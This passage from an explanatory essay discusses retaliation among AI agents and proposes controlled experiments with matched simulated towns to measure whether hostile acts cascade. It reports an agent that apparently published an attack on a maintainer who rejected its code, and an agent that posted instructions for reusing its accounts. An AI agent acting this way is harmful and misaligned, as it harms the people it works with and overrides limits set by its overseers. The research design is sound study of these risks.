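A case from February 2026 looks more like retaliation. A maintainer rejected an agent's code, and the agent reportedly published an attack on the maintainer. An agent could respond to a rejection as if it were hostile, even though it isn't. What we can learn about agents from this case depends heavily on how much the owner steered this one, because an attack made on the owner's orders would be stronger evidence about the owner than about the agent.

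Each of these incidents was a conflict between one agent and a person, and neither involved agents retaliating against each other. The contact between agents in July was friendly. One Mythos 5 agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. These agents were in separate runs and had no assigned way to communicate. Agents could also spread accusations through public messages like these.

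We also can't infer much from the lack of feuds in such reports, because feuds may go unnoticed when no one is monitoring the agents. AISI discovered the July attack through general network security, not agent monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in several recent incidents of this kind.

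### A decisive experiment

Researchers could use saved copies of a town to test whether one hostile act causes others, as well as to test a conciliator. In one copy, the program would make an agent steal from another. In the other copy, the same agent would do something harmless at that moment. The researchers would repeat this with many towns and compare the average number of hostile acts on each later day between the two sets of copies. Any lasting difference would be the effect of the theft, and the growth factor would be one day's difference divided by the previous day's.

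The figures below are invented to show why the matched copy is necessary.

| Hostile acts per day | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, with the theft | 12.0 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Town A, without it | 10.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
| **Difference** | **2.0** | **1.6** | **1.3** | **1.0** |
| Town B, with the theft | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Town B, without it | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
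| **Difference** | **2.0** | **2.4** | **2.9** | **3.5** |

Town A is more violent and getting worse, but the effect of the theft there shrinks by a fifth each day, a growth factor of 0.8. The theft has started a cascade in Town B, which is calmer, because its effect there grows by a fifth each day, a growth factor of 1.2. Someone who only counted crimes would wrongly conclude that the cascade was in Town A.

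The experiment needs many runs because two copies of a town will diverge even if nobody steals anything. As a rule of thumb, researchers need about 16 × (s/d)² runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, where d is the difference and s is the standard deviation between runs. If a theft led to five extra hostile acts in a week and the weekly total had a standard deviation of 20, they would need 256 runs with the theft and 256 without it. Counting only acts that involved the thief or the victim might cut the standard deviation to five, and then 16 runs of each would be enough. That count would miss agents that imitated the theft, so it would be best to report both. Distinguishing a growth factor of 0.95 from one of 1.05 would take even more runs.

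The planted agent should offend once and then act normally. The platform that Akkil and colleagues built can simulate an agent that goes rogue, but if that agent kept attacking, nobody could tell how much of the later violence was a response to its first offence. It would also be worth varying the offence, from an insult to a fire, because a group with some goodwill might absorb a small incident but not a large one.

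To study agents at work, researchers could replace the town with a shared software project that has ordinary tools and plainly worded descriptions. The planted incident might be one agent overwriting another's work or taking credit for it. The victim could undo the offender's changes, reject its code or ignore its requests, and researchers would log each response. They would also record how often agents mentioned being tested, and check whether those agents were more forgiving. If the growth factor stayed well below one with several current models, a company could treat an occasional overwritten file as a minor problem that is unlikely to escalate.
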